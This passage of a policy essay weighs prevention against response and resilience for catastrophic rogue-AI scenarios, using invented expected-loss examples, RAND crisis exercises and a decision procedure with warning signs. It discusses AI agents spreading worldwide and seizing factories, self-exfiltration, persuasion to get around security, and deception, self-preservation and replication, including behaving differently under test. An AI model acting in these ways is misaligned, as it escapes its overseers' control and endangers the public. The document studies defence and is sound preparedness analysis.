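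The companies have committed to less than their leaders have called for. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could reveal a rival's cheating sooner. But the companies have not agreed on a pace, so the evaluators do not yet have an agreement to check them against.

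On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

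Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement could build some of the trust that a stable pause needs, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down or admit inspectors.

The public calls for a joint slowdown also don't show whether the companies are in Preemption or Trust. Each side would prefer that everybody paused in both, so an executive could sincerely call for a slowdown and keep racing in either. The difference would appear only if one company verifiably slowed down. The others would then follow it in Trust but overtake it in Preemption.

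## Deciding between prevention and response

When responding to a scenario would achieve little, effort aimed at that scenario should go into avoiding it. This seems to apply when rivals won't hold back, when problems outgrow the response, and when nobody can undo the changes. Vermeer ends his study of last resorts against a rogue AI with the same advice, writing that if no effective solution exists once the crisis has begun, it is imperative never to encounter it.

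This argument seems sound as a comparison between two ways of dealing with one scenario. But it doesn't show that prevention deserves more money than response overall, and it assumes that prevention is possible.

### What prevention and response are worth

Suppose a government faces a resistant scenario with a 20% chance. The loss there is 90 on some agreed scale, or 86 with the best response. In all other futures the loss is 40, or 20 with the best response. (The numbers are invented.)

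| | Chance | Loss without response | Loss with best response | Expected saving from response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant scenario | 20% | 90 | 86 | 0.8 |
| All other futures | 80% | 40 | 20 | 16 |

Response lowers the expected loss from 50 to 33.2, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the futures where it works well. If a prevention programme cuts the chance of the resistant scenario from 20% to 15% with the responses in place, the country loses 20 instead of 86 in five cases out of a hundred. This lowers the expected loss by another 0.05 × 66 = 3.3.

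For the resistant scenario, prevention saves 3.3 and response saves 0.8. Responses to the other futures save 16, which is more than the 13.2 that a programme would save even if it eliminated the resistant scenario completely. If the government could afford only the prevention programme or the responses for the other futures, and they cost the same, it should choose the responses.

People who disagree about the 20% chance of the resistant scenario can still agree on how the options rank. A five-point cut in that chance saves 3.3 whatever the starting chance, which is more than response saves inside the resistant scenario as long as the starting chance is below about 82%. Response in the other futures saves more than the five-point cut over almost the same range. The size of the cut is less certain than the starting chance, because nobody can measure how much a treaty or security rule changes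 the chance of something that has never happened.

Prevention and response also help each other. Without any responses, the same five-point cut would save only 2.5, because the futures the country enters instead would be worse. The saving also depends on what those futures are. Strict rules might stop a reckless company at home but leave an equally reckless one abroad in the lead. If half of the five points went to a future with a loss of 80, the programme would save 1.8 instead of 3.3.

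None of these figures includes costs. If a better response to the resistant scenario costs $1 billion and the prevention programme costs $10 billion, response saves 0.8 points per billion dollars and prevention saves 0.33. Prevention is better value only if it costs less than about four times as much as response. Part of the response may be free, because teams and backup systems the government built for other futures would still exist in the resistant one.

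### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, split the problem into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming a global one, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c · g · e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

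Because p is the product of c, g and e, halving any one of them halves p. The researchers therefore advise asking which one people can halve the most times for a given amount of money, and paying less attention to percentage points. For example, if c is 10%, g is 99% and e is 20%, then p is 1.98%. Cutting g by ten percentage points lowers p only to 1.78%, but cutting e by ten points lowers it to 0.99%.

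Their example of a hopeless layer is a large asteroid. If one hits the Earth and causes a catastrophe, the damage will very probably be global, so g is close to 1 and almost impossible to reduce. They conclude that money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids, and to securing food production for the survivors.

When response in this narrow sense is futile, then, the model implies putting effort into both of the other layers. An argument that offers only "prevention or response" can easily leave out the third layer. A government might be unable to stop a rogue AI from spreading through the world's networks but still be able to store food, keep paper copies of medical records and maintain hand-operated water pumps. If those measures would save a lot, the scenario isn't resistant. All the effort belongs in prevention only when neither g nor e can be changed.

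Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping a risk, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They add that this holds only for a fairly large budget, since a small one may be spent before the cheap improvements in a single layer run out.

The model counts only extinction. Halving c halves the number of catastrophes of every size, but halving e does nothing for the people who die in a global catastrophe that humanity survives. Anyone who also cares about the smaller disasters therefore has another reason to favour prevention. The model also leaves out conflicts between layers, such as travel restrictions in a pandemic that slow research on a treatment. Finally, it divides money among the defences against one risk but doesn't address how much that risk should get compared with others, which was the most important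 question in the invented example.

### Hopeless from which day?

Vermeer argues for prevention by examining what the United States could do alone and at short notice. One option is to disable computers with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions. He estimates that 50 to 100 detonations would cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong field, and about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside it tenfold, which might let many of the computers survive. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

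Cutting the internet is hard for a different reason. It has many parts, including more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. The root servers, which help translate website names into numerical addresses, are an easier target because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But shutting them down would disrupt people, who need the names, more than a capable AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

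Vermeer thinks AI tools are more promising. A program built to hunt the rogue AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But if people gave the program enough freedom to win, they might not be able to control it.

He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that would need long negotiations with other countries during the crisis. He also concludes that governments would have other options if they had coordinated and planned beforehand, including rapid local and national responses. So his study supports both prevention and preparing to respond.

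Vermeer has also studied how to prepare. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a 2025 paper in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose security designs that use physical and informational limits even a superintelligent AI could not get around. The AI would have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people, which might fail or expose it. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* also reports optimism at RAND about protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Nobody has tried these proposals against such an attacker, but they suggest that preparing years ahead may give a government some chance in a crisis that would otherwise be nearly hopeless.

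Gruetzemacher bases his framework on this. He separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible", and argues that preparation can move cases from the second group to the first. His examples include hardware that blocks an autonomous machine from acting without cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that let people shut down energy systems quickly.

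He also says that the impossible cases need no response plan, which goes too far. He acknowledges that these cases would vary in severity, and people who can't regain control may still be able to limit the harm.

A backup water system that a city builds in 2027 and uses in an attack in 2029 is a response, because it doesn't make the attack any less likely, but somebody has to start it two years early. Many claims that no strategy would help are only about what people could improvise on the day of the attack.

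### What RAND's crisis exercises found

The best evidence about improvising comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour sessions in which officials and analysts respond to an invented AI crisis. Girven, whose team runs them, reports holding 52 sessions on nine scenarios within a year and says their goal is preparedness.

In the scenario with rogue AI agents, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the country. A week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, backups for critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan, all of which a government would have to build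 beforehand.

Participants also needed to know who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government could hardly do both, so better tools for tracing attacks would be valuable even if they didn't stop any. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure.

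RAND has run a larger series on biological weapons, with ten exercises and 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would let the response start when fewer people were infected but would not prevent the release.

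The exercises show what experienced people want to use but don't have. They can't show how much any of it would help, because nobody compared outcomes with and without it. Players in the rogue-AI scenario were also told that the agents had already spread, so citing their pessimism as proof that containment fails would be circular. Of the 50 participants in that scenario's four sessions, 33 were analysts with no government role listed.

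### Whether prevention is any easier

A future that is hard to handle may also be hard to prevent. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes how 24 American experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures in January and February 2025. The experts doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical over three rounds of assessment. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. Prevention that needs several countries also faces problems of trust and enforcement between rivals.

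This weakens the case for prevention, but prevention may still be better because the alternative is a response that barely works. In the invented example, suppose the programme has a chance q of achieving its five-point cut and otherwise achieves nothing. It then saves 3.3q on average, which is more than the 0.8 saved by response if q is above about 24%. A prevention effort can therefore be the better choice even if it will probably fail, provided that it isn't too expensive and that failure does no damage of its own.

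The experts also made their forecast more than a year and a half ago, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Those events may have made some measures more feasible, though getting a law passed is much harder than getting a call for restraint.

### Small gains when the stakes are vast

Even the four points that response saves in the resistant scenario can matter a great deal. If each point stands for ten million lives, response there saves 8 million lives in expectation, and the five-point cut from prevention saves 33 million. Higher stakes multiply both figures by the same factor, so they are a reason to spend more in total but don't change the ranking of prevention and response.

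The ranking changes once prevention has failed. The five-point cut is no longer possible, and only the four points can still be gained. A government that had prepared nothing because its analysts had classed the scenario as hopeless would miss out on them.

### How preparation changes the odds

Preparing a response may also affect the chance of the resistant scenario, although the example has so far assumed that only prevention does. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system considering a takeover would face more uncertainty if infrastructure were resilient and the plans to contain the system were credible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to states. Drawing on the Cold War, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled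 weapons, so that rivals have less reason to attack and American leaders keep more options open.

Even weak deterrence could be worth more than the response itself. If preparation lowered the chance of the resistant scenario from 20% to 18%, that alone would save about 1.3, compared with 0.8 from using the response.

Preparation could also have the opposite effect. A company that trusts the government to contain a rogue model may be less careful about releasing one, and if that raised the chance by two points, preparation would do more harm than good in the resistant scenario. No study cited here measures either effect. Deterrence requires an opponent that knows about the preparations and weighs its chances, so it does nothing about what Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control, in which, for example, many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene.

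Preparation can also make leaders more willing to use the measures they have. The most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's framework include shutting down power and factories, which could kill people who depend on them. He suggests that leaders would be readier to order a shutdown if they knew that food, medicines and essential power would last. A president who knows the country has stocks of insulin, for example, may order a shutdown on the second day instead of the fifth, which could help to contain an AI.

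### Writing off the hopeless futures

One could also conclude that people should stop worrying about resistant scenarios and concentrate on futures where action can succeed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a related but more modest point, that the most concerning risks are not necessarily the most valuable to act on. If neither prevention nor response can help with a scenario, it should indeed get no money.

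The resistant scenario has to stay in the calculation, even if planners have no plan for it and spend nothing on it, because policies with other purposes can make it more likely. Suppose faster AI deployment lowers the loss in the other futures from 20 to 19 but raises the chance of the resistant scenario from 20% to 22%. A planner who looks only at the other futures sees an improvement of one point, but the expected loss across all futures rises from 33.2 to about 33.7.

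Planners also risk dismissing a scenario by mistake, because one that looks hopeless this year may only lack a capability that somebody could build by next year.

### Does AI policy already lean towards prevention?

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, conditions for release and limits on use. They contain much less about how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would work together if prevention failed. One of Mengesha's examples is that the policies have no explicit trigger or procedure for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself.

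He agrees that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. But he argues that the next dollar or hour of work may achieve more if it goes to response, which is more neglected, even if prevention matters more in total. He adds that even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably fail to contain everything.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a commercial and national case for response. He expects AI accidents to become routine however careful people are, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. A country that limits the damage well could then end up ahead of one that developed advanced AI first. He sets aside extinction and considers futures between abundance and disaster, so his argument applies mainly to the 80% of the invented example where response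 saves a lot.

Mengesha infers the imbalance from policies and the literature and doesn't measure spending or staff, so "neglected" is his judgement. Work on preparedness has grown. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to threats that include loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Gruetzemacher reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND published an initial outline for loss-of-control planning in 2025, focused on the institutions and governance that a response would need. But these are mostly studies and plans, and Mengesha's complaint is about the capacity to carry them out.

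Prevention is also weak, and a policy that favors it can still do too little of it. He says the companies have firmly committed to halting or withholding deployment when safeguards are missing. But Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

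Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to close the gap. An independent panel would choose crisis scenarios. For each one, companies and public agencies would file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and organise drills. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

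The filings could also help analysts by showing which strategies each actor says it would use in each scenario. An analyst could see, for instance, that three cloud providers all expect a fourth to trace the copies of a rogue AI. Mengesha warns that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they are. Drills would expose some of these plans, though probably not all.

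Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, unlike pausing AI development. Mengesha, however, thinks companies and governments will underinvest in it, because everyone shares the benefits while the costs fall on those who slow down or pay for standby capacity. Both may be right about different measures. Automatic cut-offs that a company installs in its own systems seem cheap enough to spread quickly, whereas a second power supply for a whole country has the cost problem Mengesha describes.

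### A decision procedure

A government or company that has found a resistant scenario could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the best outcome with the capabilities that exist today, and again with those it could build in time. If the difference is large, the scenario calls for preparation and isn't hopeless.
2. Fund responses that work in many futures. They often save the most, and some will help a little in the resistant scenario too.
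3. If the scenario is still resistant after that, list ways to make it less likely. For each, estimate how far it would cut the chance, how likely it is to succeed, and what would happen instead.
4. Compare the savings per dollar under several sets of probabilities, including any effect that preparation has on the chance of the scenario. Don't decide by the worst case alone, because strategies barely differ there.
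5. Keep some response for the resistant scenario if it is cheap, in case prevention fails.
6. Choose warning signs, and for each one name an action and a person with the authority to take it.

The last step matters more for a resistant scenario than for others, because waiting does so much harm. Suppose acting on a warning adds 5 points to the loss and has a 50% chance of averting the scenario, which is otherwise certain if the warning is genuine. Averting it reduces the loss by 66 points, so acting is worthwhile if more than about 15% of such warnings are genuine. Once the scenario has begun, the best response reduces the loss by only 4 points, so a measure that adds 5 is no longer worth taking. If response could instead reduce the loss to 30, averting the scenario would save only 10 points, and acting early would just break even if every warning were genuine. A government should therefore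 tolerate far more false alarms when responding later would help little.

Useful signs are those that show response becoming harder. The ones below are suggestions, and nobody has tested them as predictors.

| What closes off the response | Sign to watch | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| The problem outgrows the responders | In tests, AI agents copy themselves faster than investigators can trace them | Restrict the agents' access to outside networks |
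| People notice too late | The time between a breach and its discovery gets longer | Require companies to report incidents |
| A necessary part is missing | A major cloud provider drops out of emergency drills | Arrange another way to cut off its machines |
| The way back disappears | Few staff can still run a service without AI | Require regular practice in manual operation |

Somani and colleagues list deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication among the warning signs researchers have already identified in advanced models. They also report that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a worrying result should count for more than a reassuring one.

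False alarms do harm beyond the unnecessary action they prompt. Mengesha notes that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, and that monitoring of indicators lapses into occasional check-ins unless somebody keeps funding it. One way to limit the harm from false alarms is to begin with steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring, and to keep the more demanding ones for when several signs appear together.

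A sign is also useless if it appears too late for the action it is meant to trigger. If cutting off the suspect machines takes a day and the sign gives a week's notice, the government can wait for the sign, unless the cut-off first requires a new law.
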